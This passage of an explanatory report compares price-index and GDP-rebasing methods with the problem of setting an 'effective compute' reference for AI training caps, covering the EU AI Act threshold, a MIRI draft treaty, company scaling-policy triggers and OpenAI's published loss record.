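| Cost of the year 2 basket | $240 | $300 | $360 |
| Index with the year 2 basket, year 2 = 100 | 80 | 100 | 120 |

Re-referencing the first index from year 1 to year 2 divides every value by 1.5, so prices still rise by 33.3% between years 2 and 3. With the year 2 basket, they rise by only 20%, because people spent a smaller share of their money on bread in year 2 than in year 1.

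Official inflation rates are also stable when the reference period changes. BLS publishes its main CPI with both 1967 = 100 and 1982–84 = 100. In every year from 2000 to 2005, the two versions gave the same inflation rate to one decimal place.

In an effective-compute index, the regulator's equivalent of adopting a new basket is to compare recipes at a new loss. In the earlier calculations, moving the comparison from a loss of 3.21 to one of 2.66 raised the transformer's gain over the LSTM from 365 to about 3,600, which a change of base year could not have done.

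### Lowe and Young weights

Spending surveys take time, so an agency usually has to combine old weights with newer base prices, which it can do in two ways. Suppose that in year 2 the agency in the example has spending data only for year 1, when people spent half their money on bread and half on eggs.

A Lowe index keeps the old quantities and values them at the new base prices, which statisticians call price-updating. The 50 loaves now cost $200 and the eggs still cost $100, so bread's weight rises from one half to two thirds. In year 3 the price of bread rises by 50% and the price of eggs does not change, so the index rises by 33.3%.

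A Young index keeps the old spending shares instead, so half the weight stays on bread and the index rises by 25%. This is closer than the other method's result to the 20% that the agency would have found with year 2 purchases.

The Lowe weights are right if people buy the same quantities after prices change, and the Young weights are right if they cut back on a product just enough to keep its share of their spending constant. In the example, they cut back on bread even more, and its share falls to 40%. The IMF cites studies with Danish, American and New Zealand data in which the Lowe index generally rose faster than the Young index, and both rose faster than indices that allow for substitution. It concludes that price-updating may not be the best approach for a CPI.

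The Lowe and Young indices can differ very little. In the IMF's worked example for food and soft drinks, prices more than doubled between the survey year and the introduction of the new weights, yet in the following month the Lowe index rose by 1.37% and the Young index by 1.36%. The choice of weights made little difference because the prices of nearly all the products rose by between 0.5% and 2% that month.

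A regulator faces a similar choice when it replaces an LSTM with a transformer as the reference. It can keep the loss constant and recalculate the compute, as a Lowe index keeps quantities constant. Or it can keep the reference recipe's compute at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which lowers the loss at which it compares recipes from 3.21 to 2.66. This is closer to a Young index, which holds spending shares constant and lets quantities adjust. The first option is better for a cap, because the regulator still wants to stop developers at the same loss.

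### Linking the old and new series

After choosing new weights, an agency has to connect the new index to the old one. Statistics Canada does this in a link month, at whose prices it values both baskets. The procedure has four steps:

1. The agency converts a year's spending on each product into a monthly amount at the prices of the month before that year began. It assumes that people bought the same quantities every month.
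2. It adjusts these amounts for price changes up to the link month, so that the old and new baskets have values at common prices.
3. From the following month, it uses the new basket to calculate how much prices have changed since the link month.
4. It multiplies the result by the level that the old index had reached in the link month.

The second step is to price-update the new basket's weights, so that the basket enters as a Lowe index. In the 2026 update, price-updating raised the weight of transportation from 17.87% to 18.54%.

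If year 2 is the link period in the bread-and-eggs example, the old index stands at 150 and the new one at 100. Their ratio, 1.5, is the linking factor. In year 3 the new index stands at 120, so the continuous series reads

120 × 1.5 = 180

The index would have been 200 with the old basket. The series has no jump in year 2, but its growth is measured with different baskets before and after that year. After Statistics Canada introduced its 2013 basket, the Canadian CPI with 2002 = 100 was a chain of seven baskets.

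The IMF prefers the old and new series to overlap for a full year, although it accepts a single month for agencies that update their weights annually. If an agency sets both series to average 100 over the overlap year, they can still differ at the end of it. In the IMF's example, the old series is at 101.0 in December and the new one is at 100.8, so the agency multiplies the new series by 1.00172 to remove the gap.

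Frequent linking can make an index drift. In the ABS sock example, a Laspeyres series linked in every period ends at 101.6, although prices and quantities have returned to their starting values. Seasonal prices can cause the same kind of drift, and the ABS reports general agreement that agencies should not link more than once a year.

For an effective-compute index, the overlap would be a comparison of the old and new reference recipes on the same test, with operations counted by the same rules. On the fitted curves, reaching a loss of 2.66 takes 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP with the LSTM and 2.6 × 10^22 with the early transformer, so the linking factor is about 1,800. Multiplying this by the modern transformer's gain of 2.0 over the early one gives a gain of about 3,600 on the old LSTM scale, the same as in a direct comparison.

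The regulator has to measure the linking factor, like the gain itself, at the loss that the cap enforces. At a loss of 3.21, the gain from the LSTM to the early transformer is only 234. If the regulator used this as the linking factor, it would calculate the modern transformer's gain as 468, and a cap of 4.7 × 10^25 LSTM-equivalent FLOP would let a modern transformer use 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP, almost eight times too much. The mistake would not show up as a jump in the published index in the month of the change.

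### Contracts and payments tied to an index

Many contracts raise a rent, wage or price in line with an official index. The BLS's *Producer Price Index (PPI) Guide for Price Adjustment* estimates that agreements worth trillions of dollars use the agency's indices of the prices that producers receive. In Canada, pension programmes, income tax deductions and some social payments follow the CPI. People who draft these agreements have to plan for changes in the index, as would a legislator who tied a compute cap to one.

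BLS recommends adjusting payments by the percentage change in an index. In its example, an index rises from 178.4 to 187.7, or 5.2%, so a price of $1,000 becomes $1,052. The same rise is 9.3 index points, but it would be 5.2 points if BLS re-referenced the index so that the first month equalled 100. BLS therefore strongly discourages contracts based on points. Likewise, if a rule lowered a compute cap by a fixed number of FLOP for every point an efficiency index rose, re-referencing the index would change the size of the reduction.

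A contract should also name the base month rather than state its index value. In an example from BLS, a clause has the parties divide the current index by 103.9, the value for January 2010. If the index were re-referenced, 103.9 would be wrong, but "the index value for January 2010" would still work. Statistics Canada's *Price Adjustment Guide for Contract Escalation* gives the same advice.

BLS publications differ on whether a contract should name the index reference period. The producer price guide advises against tying a contract to a particular one, because the agency doesn't keep publishing the data on old bases. *Writing an escalation contract using the Consumer Price Index* (Crawford and Stewart 2012) recommends stating the period for clarity and suggests that the contract could also say how to handle a change. BLS's *How to Use the Consumer Price Index for Escalation* likewise includes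 the base period in the description of the series and recommends a procedure for major revisions. The advice is compatible if a contract identifies the current series and says that its official successor will apply after a change.

When an index gets new weights, contracts that use it need more detailed instructions. Statistics Canada suggests that a contract name a successor series, or a rule for finding one, and the period in which to link the two. Its example is a $1,000 contract in which 80% of the price follows an index for chemicals. In December 2019, the old series stood at 109.9 and the new one at 100.5, so linking them in that month gives a factor of 1.0935. The contract price then falls to about $984 by February 2020. If the parties had instead linked the series in January, when the old one was still at 109.9 but the new one had fallen to 100, the February price would be about $988.

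US inflation-protected bonds have the most formal rules. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the Treasury keeps using the CPI on the reference base that applied when it issued a bond, for as long as BLS publishes that version. The Treasury must replace the index if BLS discontinues it, or if the Secretary of the Treasury judges that a fundamental change to it materially harms investors. The Treasury has to consult BLS about the substitute, but the Secretary makes the final decision.

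The regulations also cover a missing month. If BLS does not publish the CPI for month M by the end of the following month, the Treasury extends the last twelve-month trend:

CPI(M) = CPI(M−1) × [CPI(M−1) / CPI(M−13)]^(1/12)

The US Treasury needed this rule after a lapse in government funding in 2025. *Treasury Uses Index Contingency Provisions for Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities* (2025) set the estimated October figure at 325.604. Under the regulations, payments are still based on such an estimate even if BLS later publishes the actual number.

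### Which rules suit a training cap

The contract rules also work well for laws that use an effective-compute index. A law that specifies the target loss and leaves K to be calculated would remain correct after a change of unit, like a contract that names January 2010. The law should also state who may replace the recipe, at what loss the old and new recipes must overlap, and what happens if a measurement is late. Extending the last trend is a reasonable stopgap for a missing month of the CPI, since at 3% annual inflation it changes the index by about 0.25%. The same method could be badly wrong over a missed annual review of effective compute, because published estimates of the yearly efficiency gain include both threefold and twentyfold.

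The Treasury's practice of ignoring revisions would be dangerous for a cap. If better settings halve the compute that the new reference recipe needs, the regulator would have to recalculate the linking factor from the improved curve to keep the cap where it was. Leaving the factor unchanged would double the cap.

Recent bases are useful for a cap because they require much less extrapolation. Observing the reference recipe at the target loss means training a model to the limit that the cap enforces, using more compute than the cap allows, so the regulator will probably have to extrapolate from smaller runs. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the full run would take 2 × 10^24 FLOP if current methods are twice as efficient as the reference, and 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP if they are 3,600 times as efficient.

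Replacing the reference recipe every year would be a mistake if each replacement required a new, independently estimated link to the old one. If five links each overstated the gain by 10%, the errors would compound and make the cap 38% too low. The regulator can measure current methods as often as it likes without replacing the reference recipe, and could keep that recipe until its scaling curve diverges noticeably from those of newer ones.

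Price statisticians also have to estimate missing data, but usually for a small part of an index. In an IMF example, an agency adds corned beef and brisket to the basket but has no earlier prices for them, so it uses the price trend of stew beef for brisket and of meat in general for corned beef. The two products account for 1.3% of spending on food and soft drinks. In an effective-compute index with an old reference, the entire comparison could depend on an extrapolated curve.

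A regulator can repeat an old measurement, which a price agency often cannot do. BLS could not collect its survey prices for October 2025 and carried forward those from September. Bloomberg's *BLS Axes October CPI Report, Sets Dec. 18 for November Data* (2025) reported that the agency could not recover some of the missing data. A training recipe can remain usable for decades only if the regulator archives everything that defines it and software that can still run it.

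## What rebasing has done to official statistics

An outdated base has distorted official statistics in two ways. In the United States, old prices gave computers too much weight in real GDP, which made recent growth look too fast. In Ghana and Nigeria, statisticians had missed large parts of the economy, and measured GDP rose by more than half once they counted those parts. Agencies call both corrections rebasing, but only the American one came mainly from replacing the base prices, so it is the closer parallel to replacing a reference recipe.

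### Computers in American GDP

Nominal GDP is the value of a country's output at current prices. Real GDP removes the effect of price changes, so it should rise only when the country produces more. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US figures, used to value every year's output at the prices of a single base year, which in 1995 was 1987.

Computers made this method unreliable. Between 1982 and 1987, computer prices fell 17% a year and computer output rose 34% a year, according to a Bureau of Economic Analysis article (1995). In 1977 a small mainframe might have cost $800,000, the price of 18 new houses. A system of the same capacity cost $80,000 by 1987, slightly less than one house, and perhaps $30,000 by 1995, less than a quarter of a house. In 1995, real GDP in 1987 prices still counted that system as about four fifths of a house.

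Buyers tend to switch to goods that become relatively cheaper, so the output of these goods grows fastest. An index that uses old base-year prices gives that growth too much weight, which economists call substitution bias. For years before the base year, the index gives that growth too little weight, because it values goods such as early computers at later, lower prices.

In *Chain-weighting*, a 1995 article for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Steindel imagines an economy that makes only potato chips and computers. Between 1977 and 1992, chip production rises from 10,000 to 13,000 bags, and the price of a bag rises from $2.00 to $3.50. Every five years, computer production doubles and the price of a computer halves, so production rises from one machine to eight and the price falls from $10,000 to $1,250. Total output grows from $30,000 to $106,000 at 1977 prices, but from $36,250 to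 $55,500 at 1992 prices.

| Prices used | Growth in output, 1977–92 |
|---|---|
| 1977 | 253% |
| 1982 | 142% |
| 1987 | 82% |
| 1992 | 53% |
| Average of start and end prices for each five years, linked | 108% |

In January 1996, BEA adopted a method like the one in the last row. For each pair of neighbouring years, it calculates a Fisher index, which is the geometric mean of growth measured at the earlier year's prices and growth measured at the later year's. It then links the yearly results into a series, and the choice of base year affects only the unit of that series. For the first five years of Steindel's example, this method would give √(1.40 × 1.25) = 1.32, or growth of 32%.

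BEA compared the two methods and found that the error in the old one grew with distance from 1987. It found no significant bias in growth between 1987 and 1992, but the old method overstated growth by an average of 0.6 percentage points a year in 1993 and 1994, and by 0.8 points from the third quarter of 1994 onwards. Computers explained about 60 percent of the overstatement in the last quarter of 1994 and about 75 percent in the first quarter of 1995, so other goods contributed too.

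The 1996 revision changed more than the formula. BEA also began to count government investment, used a new method for depreciation and brought in better data. BEA's *Survey of Current Business* (1996) separates the effect of the new formula from the rest:

| Period | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Effect of the new formula alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959–87 | 3.1% | 3.4% | +0.3 points |
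| 1987–94 | 2.4% | 2.3% | −0.2 points |
| 1959–94 | 3.0% | 3.2% | +0.2 points |

The new formula lowered measured growth between 1987 and 1994 by 0.2 percentage points, and revisions to nominal GDP lowered it by another 0.1, but other changes added 0.2. The published growth rate therefore fell by only 0.1 points, half the effect of the formula, so the total revision understates how much the old base had distorted growth.

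The effect was much larger for business equipment, the category that includes computers. BEA cut its growth for 1987–94 from 6.9% to 4.9% a year, and the formula accounted for 1.4 percentage points of the cut. Figures for single years also changed a lot. The old figures showed growth rising from 2.3% in 1992 to 3.1% in 1993, while the new ones showed it falling from 2.7% to 2.2%, partly because of new data.

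In 1997 BEA extended the new series back to 1929. This raised estimated growth between 1929 and 1958 from 2.8% to 3.4% a year, largely because of the new formula. The 0.6-point revision is twice as large as the one for 1959–87, as expected for a period further from the base year.

### The price of keeping or replacing the base

BEA used to limit the error by moving the base year forward about every five years. The move from 1982 to 1987 prices helped lower measured growth for 1977–90 by 0.2 percentage points a year. Each move made the recent figures more accurate but the older ones less so. Landefeld and Parker, in *BEA's Chain Indexes, Time Series, and Measures of Long-Term Economic Growth* (1997), call the result "the rewriting of economic history". They report that the size of these revisions became an issue in debates about budget projections and monetary policy.

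By the late 1990s, even a five-year-old base would have seriously distorted growth figures. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, calculated US growth for 1998 at the prices of four different years. It was 4.5% at 1995 prices, 6.5% at 1990 prices, 18.8% at 1980 prices and 37.4% at 1970 prices. He thinks these figures understate the problem, because he used broader categories of goods than BEA does. If BEA had kept its old method, moving the base from 1990 to 1995 would have cut measured growth for 1998 by two percentage points.

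A drawback of chain-type GDP is that its components no longer add up to the total. When Landefeld and Parker added up the contributions of spending categories to the expansion of 1954 to 1957 in chained 1992 dollars, 8.4% of the growth was unaccounted for. With a base in the middle of the expansion, the remainder almost vanished, and the share of growth that came from business equipment rose from 6.2% to 10.1%. Whelan warns against simply subtracting computers from GDP. In his example, doing so greatly exaggerates their role by making the rest of the economy appear to grow by 2.1% a year between 1996 and 1998, compared with 3.8% for the whole.

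Some critics opposed BEA's switch to a chain-type measure because it would lower reported growth just when they believed high technology was speeding growth up. Steindel replied that reported growth would also have fallen if BEA had only moved the base to 1992, and that keeping 1987 prices to report higher growth was hard to defend. He expected little effect on policy, because consumer prices, employment and the budget deficit would not change. The new measure did show a larger slowdown in US growth between 1959–72 and 1973–94, of 1.6 percentage points instead of the 1.3 measured with fixed prices. *Analytical Perspectives*, a volume of the 1997 budget, explains that the government also adopted the chain-type measure for its budget projections.

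### Ghana in 2010

In November 2010 Ghana moved the base year of its national accounts from 1993 to 2006. The new estimate put the economy at 44 billion cedis, 60% larger than earlier estimates. Grace Bediako, the government statistician, said the figures confirmed suspicions that the economy had been grossly undervalued for at least five years (MyJoyOnline, *Ghana attains middle income status*).

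New base prices cannot explain a jump like this, because nominal GDP values output at current prices whichever year's prices the real series uses. The estimate for a given year rises only if statisticians count more output or value it differently, and Ghana did both. The old series followed the United Nations' 1968 accounting rules, and the new one followed the 1993 rules (Tribe and Huq 2019, *Ghana's new national income data series*). GhanaWeb (2010) also lists improved data sources and an updated classification of industries.

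In practice the two kinds of change are hard to separate, since an agency that has not updated its base prices for many years has often not updated its surveys either. Their effects can still be very different. In the United States, BEA's revision raised nominal GDP for 1994 by 2.9%, with 1.9 points coming from changes in definition, the rest from better data and methods, and none from replacing 1987 prices.

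Ghana's next rebasing, from 2006 to 2013, had a smaller effect. It raised nominal GDP for 2017 from 206 to 257 billion cedis, according to Bloomberg's *Ghana's Economy Is Now 25% Bigger After Data Overhaul*. The agency again added new data sources when it changed the base year.

### Nigeria in 2014 and 2025

Nigeria kept 1990 as its base year for more than two decades before moving to 2010. *Measuring Better* (Kale, 2014), a speech by the country's statistician-general, presented the results in April 2014. The figures for 2013 were forecasts.

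| Year | Nominal GDP, old series (trillion naira) | Nominal GDP, new series (trillion naira) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 34.0 | 54.2 | 59.5% |
| 2011 | 37.4 | 63.3 | 69.1% |
| 2012 | 40.5 | 71.2 | 75.6% |
| 2013 | 42.4 | 80.2 | 89.2% |

Press reports often gave the increase as 89%, which was the figure for 2013. For 2010, the new base year, it was 59.5%. The old series missed much of the economy in 2010 and fell further behind each year, growing by only 25% over the three years while the new series grew by 48%.

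*Measuring Better*, a set of answers from the National Bureau of Statistics (NBS), shows where the missing output was. The agency expanded its survey sampling list from 83,733 businesses to 851,628, and the number of trading businesses on it rose from about 17,000 to 502,000. In telecommunications, the old method counted only the turnover and costs of active phone lines, and the new one added text messages, internet services and handsets. The industry's estimated output for 2010 rose 19-fold, from 0.26 to 4.93 trillion naira. Film and music, which had no entry of their own in the old series, contributed another 0.48 trillion.

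Some estimates fell, including that of oil and gas output, which NBS cut by 42% after getting new information from oil companies about what they spent on inputs. The revision changed the apparent structure of the economy as well as its size, raising the share of services from 24% to 50% and lowering that of industry from 46% to 26%.

*GDP Rebasing and Re-benchmarking* (Kale, 2018) distinguishes rebasing, which replaces the prices and weights, from re-benchmarking, which adds activities that the old accounts left out. By these definitions, the rise in nominal GDP came from re-benchmarking. NBS calls both operations "rebasing" for the convenience of its readers, and most news reports do the same.

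The new figures for real growth are harder to interpret because they depend on the base prices. NBS's *A Note on GDP Rebasing / Re-benchmarking Exercise* (2014) reports that growth rates were lower than before. NBS explains that it had moved some food-processing firms from agriculture to manufacturing and now measured growth over a larger base with many more services. It warns that comparing the new rates with the old ones is likely to mislead, but does not calculate how much of the difference came from the new prices. At first it revised only the years from 2010 onwards, so Nigeria had no consistent series across the change until NBS could recalculate the earlier years.

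NBS planned to rebase again in 2016, with 2015 as the base year, but did not do so until July 2025, when it moved the base to 2019. Frontier Africa Reports' *Nigeria's GDP Jumps on Rebasing, 1Q up +3.13%* shows that this rebasing also combined a new base year with new methods. Financial Nigeria's *Nigeria's GDP climbs to $243 billion after rebasing* gives the increase in nominal GDP as 41.7%, compared with 59.7% in the previous rebasing, which is slightly more than the preliminary figure in the table. Oluka (2025), in *NBS Factsheet*, reports that the new estimate for 2024 was 35.4% above the old one.

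The 41.7% probably refers to 2019, since the accompanying figure is for the previous base year. If so, the gap narrowed over the next five years, whereas it had widened after 2010. An old series can miss a large but fairly stable part of the economy without falling steadily further behind.

Africa Check's *Nigeria rebases its economy again* (2025) reports that an official called the rebasing overdue, while an economics professor called it an abuse of statistics. An agency that rebases at irregular intervals is more open to that accusation than one with a fixed schedule, because people will ask why it acted when it did.

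### Whether delay makes the jump larger

In both Ghana and Nigeria, the larger revision to GDP followed the longer gap between base years. Rebasing raised Ghana's measured GDP by 60% after a gap of 13 years and by 25% after seven. It raised Nigeria's by 59.5% after 20 years and by 41.7% after nine. Per year of delay, however, Nigeria's second revision was larger, at about 3.9% compounded, compared with 2.4% for the first.

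The relationship disappears in a wider comparison. NBS lists 24 other rebasings in Africa and Latin America, with the number of years between base years and the change in GDP for each. The correlation between the two is about −0.2, or about −0.1 using only the size of the change and not its direction. Rebasing raised the Democratic Republic of Congo's GDP by 66% after a gap of five years and lowered Guatemala's by 11% after a gap of 43. It lowered GDP in eight of the 24 cases. Kale also remarked that the size of the change varied widely regardless of the time between base years.

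These cases are consistent with the American evidence. Computer prices kept falling relative to other prices, so 1987 prices became a worse guide each year. The error from a gap in coverage does not necessarily grow as the base year ages. It depends on which industries the surveys miss and how fast those industries grow. Nigeria's phone companies expanded enormously after 1990, but a country whose economy changed little could keep an old base for decades with little error.

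The number of years since the base year is therefore a poor guide to when an index of training efficiency should replace its reference recipe. The United Nations used to recommend a new GDP base year every five years, according to NBS, and its 2025 guidelines recommend one every five or ten years, according to Africa Check. A fixed interval helps keep an agency from neglecting the update and protects it against accusations of political timing, but it is a weak indicator of the size of the error.

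### Limits crossed on paper

Many rules compare GDP with a fixed threshold or use it as the denominator of a ratio. A country can therefore cross a threshold when its statisticians publish rebased figures. Bediako announced that Ghana was now a lower-middle-income country, although the revision had not changed what its people earned.

Nigeria's public debt in 2012 was 7.55 trillion naira, which was 19% of GDP on the old series and 11% on the new one. NBS describes this drop as an increased allowance to borrow. If a law had limited debt to 15% of GDP, the government would have been 1.5 trillion naira over the limit on the old series but able to borrow another 3.1 trillion on the new one, with the same revenue and debts. To keep the law equally strict, parliament would have had to lower the limit to about 8.5%. A compute cap needs the same kind of conversion when its base changes.

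Lenders do not always react to such a change. NBS pointed out that the World Bank uses criteria besides GDP to decide who qualifies for its cheapest loans, and that Nigeria had begun to move to less generous terms before the revision. A rule with several criteria is less sensitive to a change of base than one that depends on a single ratio.

The American revision changed whether 1980 met the popular definition of a recession, which is two successive quarters of decline. The old figures showed US output falling for one quarter that year, and the new ones, produced 16 years after the event, showed it falling for two. BEA changed its data as well as its formula, so the new prices may not be the only cause.

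Rankings are even less stable. The 2014 revision made Nigeria the largest economy in Africa, at $510 billion. *After Rebasing, NBS Puts Nominal GDP at $243bn in 2024* (Emejo, 2025) reports that Nigeria ranked fourth after the 2025 revision, at $243 billion, behind South Africa, Egypt and Algeria. Nigeria's National Bureau of Statistics (NBS) raised its estimate of the economy both times, but between the two revisions the naira fell from about 157 to the dollar to about 1,530, which affected the ranking far more than either change of base.

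## Baselines in existing AI thresholds and proposed limits

The main existing thresholds and proposals for AI training do not specify a reference recipe. The EU's AI Act and a proposed treaty use raw FLOP. AI companies have instead measured each new model against the last one they tested, and OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested a limit based on loss. All of these rules need to account for better training methods, but most do not specify how.

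### Raw FLOP in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Under Article 51, regulators presume that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses such a risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. This unit has no base year, so a run of that size counts the same whether developers use the methods of 2024 or much better ones.

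The European Commission can correct for this. Article 51 requires it to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. The article doesn't specify a formula for the change or a model to measure it against.

It is not even clear whether the threshold should rise or fall. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the target moves as the best models improve. Suppose that each year efficiency triples and the compute used in the largest runs grows fivefold. If the Commission wanted the threshold to stay at one level of capability, it would have to lower it from 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP after two years. If it wanted to keep up with the largest runs, it would have to raise the threshold to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Both figures could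 be said to reflect the state of the art, though they differ by a factor of 225.

The mistake would be less serious for the EU threshold than for a cap, because crossing the threshold brings duties such as testing and reporting rather than a ban, and a developer can argue that its model lacks the capabilities in question. A law that forbids training above a certain level has to specify in advance whether that level is fixed or moves with the best models.

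### A treaty that freezes the methods

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, has drafted a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would have to declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and get approval in advance, and a governing body could monitor or pause them. Further training of an existing model could use up to 10^23 FLOP. People could keep using models trained before the treaty, including those whose training exceeded the limit.

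MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the agreement limits training compute rather than capabilities. Developers can estimate training compute beforehand, and outsiders can check it by monitoring the chips. Limiting capabilities would be more direct, but developers learn what a model can do only after training it, when a dangerous model may already be impossible to contain.

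MIRI argues for a cautious limit of 10^24 FLOP, rather than one derived from a forecast, because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take. It considered scaling laws, but these predict loss only for fixed methods and data quality, and someone would still have to connect the loss to dangerous capabilities. A training run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars. Some models that MIRI describes as near the frontier exceed the limit, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

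Part of this margin is an allowance for algorithmic progress. MIRI expects the treaty to take one or two years to come into force and cites an efficiency gain of about threefold a year, though it adds that recent data suggest a much faster trend. At threefold a year, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would by then match one of 3 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP using the methods available when MIRI chose the limit. The gap between the limit and DeepSeek-R1 would close in about 15 months, or in about seven if efficiency improved tenfold a year.

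The treaty would restrict research that makes AI more capable. Monitors of larger training runs would probably use a whitelist that allows algorithms that existed before the treaty and flags newer ones. The reference would in effect be everything developers knew on the day the treaty began, and the whitelist is meant to keep the compute-equivalent gain over that reference at 1. If the whitelist worked, nobody would have to measure the gain or recalibrate the cap.

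A whitelist replaces a measurement problem with an enforcement problem. Monitors might be unable to tell a new method from one that a company developed secretly before the treaty. They would also not check runs below 10^22 FLOP, and MIRI accepts the risk that illegal research at that scale could make superintelligence possible. Efficiency can also rise slightly under a whitelist without any new invention, because an old method tried only in small runs may give a larger gain near the limit.

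If the restrictions on research fail, the compute cap has to be lowered after all. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of MIRI warns that compute limits would probably stop working altogether if developers could train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip.

A falling cap would soon become hard to enforce under the treaty's monitoring rules. MIRI chose 10^22 FLOP as the start of monitoring partly so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. A cap that started at 10^24 FLOP would reach that level in a little over four years if it fell threefold a year, or in about 18 months if it fell twentyfold a year. Monitoring would cover clusters larger than 16 H100 chips. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to perform 10^24 operations, assuming they run at close to their theoretical maximum. At 40% of the maximum they would need five years, but they could perform 10^22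 operations in 18 days. Clusters too small to be monitored could therefore exceed a cap of 10^22 FLOP.

### Company triggers with a moving base

Some AI companies used effective compute in their own safety rules. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause scaling if it could not meet the safety requirements for more capable models. A footnote defined "scaling" to include algorithmic improvements as well as more compute. A count of raw FLOP would not have included the algorithmic improvements, so Anthropic promised to test for dangerous capabilities "after every 4x jump in effective compute, including if this occurs mid-training". It would also test every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

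OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for tests "whenever there is a >2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough". In its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models "every 6x in effective compute" and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

How often these rules require a test depends on how fast effective compute grows. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. If efficiency grows tenfold instead, effective compute grows 50-fold.

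| Company and trigger | Time between tests at 15-fold growth | Time between tests at 50-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2× | 3.1 months | 2.1 months |
| Anthropic, 4× | 6.1 months | 4.3 months |
| Google DeepMind, 6× | 7.9 months | 5.5 months |

Using a recent model as the reference makes the measurement much easier. The company still has the last tested model's code and data, and only has to extend its scaling curve by a factor of two to six, instead of the several orders of magnitude between an LSTM and a current model. The exact scale at which the models are compared also matters less. In Davidson's hypothetical company, effective compute grows tenfold in a year if the gain is measured at the new model's size and 7.5-fold if measured at the old model's size. All three triggers would have required a test in either case.

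These rules determine when to test, though, and don't limit capability. A company can take any number of 4× steps if its models keep passing the tests. A regulator could turn the rules into a cap only by multiplying the steps together, which would bring back linking errors.

The companies also left the unit undefined. They gave neither a formula nor a test set, and OpenAI's sentence did not specify the model from which to count the increase. One ambiguity concerns models trained for longer than the optimal scaling rule recommends, which many developers do because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. For these models, effective compute could mean the compute that the old recipe would need, at its best, to match the finished model, or it could mean the compute actually spent, multiplied by an efficiency factor that the company measured on training runs that divided compute optimally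 between model size and data.

The two definitions can give different results when a model's size isn't optimal for its training compute. Suppose a company's last tested model used 10^24 FLOP, divided optimally between parameters and text. The company then uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP and the same methods to train a model with a quarter of the optimal number of parameters on four times the optimal amount of text. Because the methods haven't changed, the efficiency factor is 1, and effective compute has grown sixfold by the second definition. But the Chinchilla formula gives this model the same loss as an optimal run with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so effective compute has grown only 3.3-fold by the first definition. Anthropic's 4× rule would therefore require a new test under the second definition but not the first.

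When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it said the model was more capable than its previous best, Claude 3 Opus, but did not reach the 4× threshold. Outsiders could not check the threshold claim without knowing which definition and scaling curve the company had used.

Later rules rely less on the multiples. Anthropic kept the 4× figure in its October 2024 revision, as one of the criteria for calling a model "notably more capable" than earlier ones. Google DeepMind instead promised in its February 2025 revision to test its most powerful models regularly, and OpenAI's April 2025 revision covered every new frontier model the company planned to release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect in February 2026 and centres on published risk reports, with a section on their scope and timing. Anthropic kept this structure in version 3.4, which has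 been in force since July and whose headings do not mention effective compute.

### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its main models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training data. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the company had tracked this kind of score privately since at least 2019. Aubard's *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (2026) gives approximate losses of 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for an unnamed model. A loss of 0.76 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.1, so on average the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

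Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He proposes common limits on loss that developers could cross after reaching milestones, such as a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning. He gives no value for the first limit.

This kind of limit applies directly to the loss, so it doesn't need a reference recipe, which would cancel out anyway. It requires a fixed test, and to predict before training whether a model would cross the limit, developers need a scaling curve for their current methods.

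Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, obtained the two rates given earlier by fitting two straight lines to the published losses, excluding OpenAI's latest internal model. The slope changes in February 2026, from 0.022 to 0.156 a year. The lines give an average rate of about 0.05 a year from the beginning of 2023 to the end of November 2026. A regulator that predicted next year's loss from this record could therefore choose among three very different rates, depending on the year it started from.

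The break may also be a one-off. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, argues that METR should have discussed a simpler explanation. OpenAI is widely thought to have failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. OpenAI could then have fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary improvements and quickly moved to larger runs. gw does not claim to be certain of this, but considers it the default explanation.

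If gw is right, neither rate is a good basis for a schedule. The slow rate would reflect a company's pretraining problems, and the fast one would reflect the same company catching up. An index would show the backlog as rapid progress in 2026, even though researchers made many of the discoveries in 2024 and 2025. A cap based on current methods would still have to fall when developers began to use those discoveries, but the regulator should not expect the same fall every year.

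In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. He also reports that OpenAI admits the test sample is small. OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o in 2024, and the published losses may not correct for that. The change could distort comparisons with GPT-4, but it could not by itself explain a break two years later.

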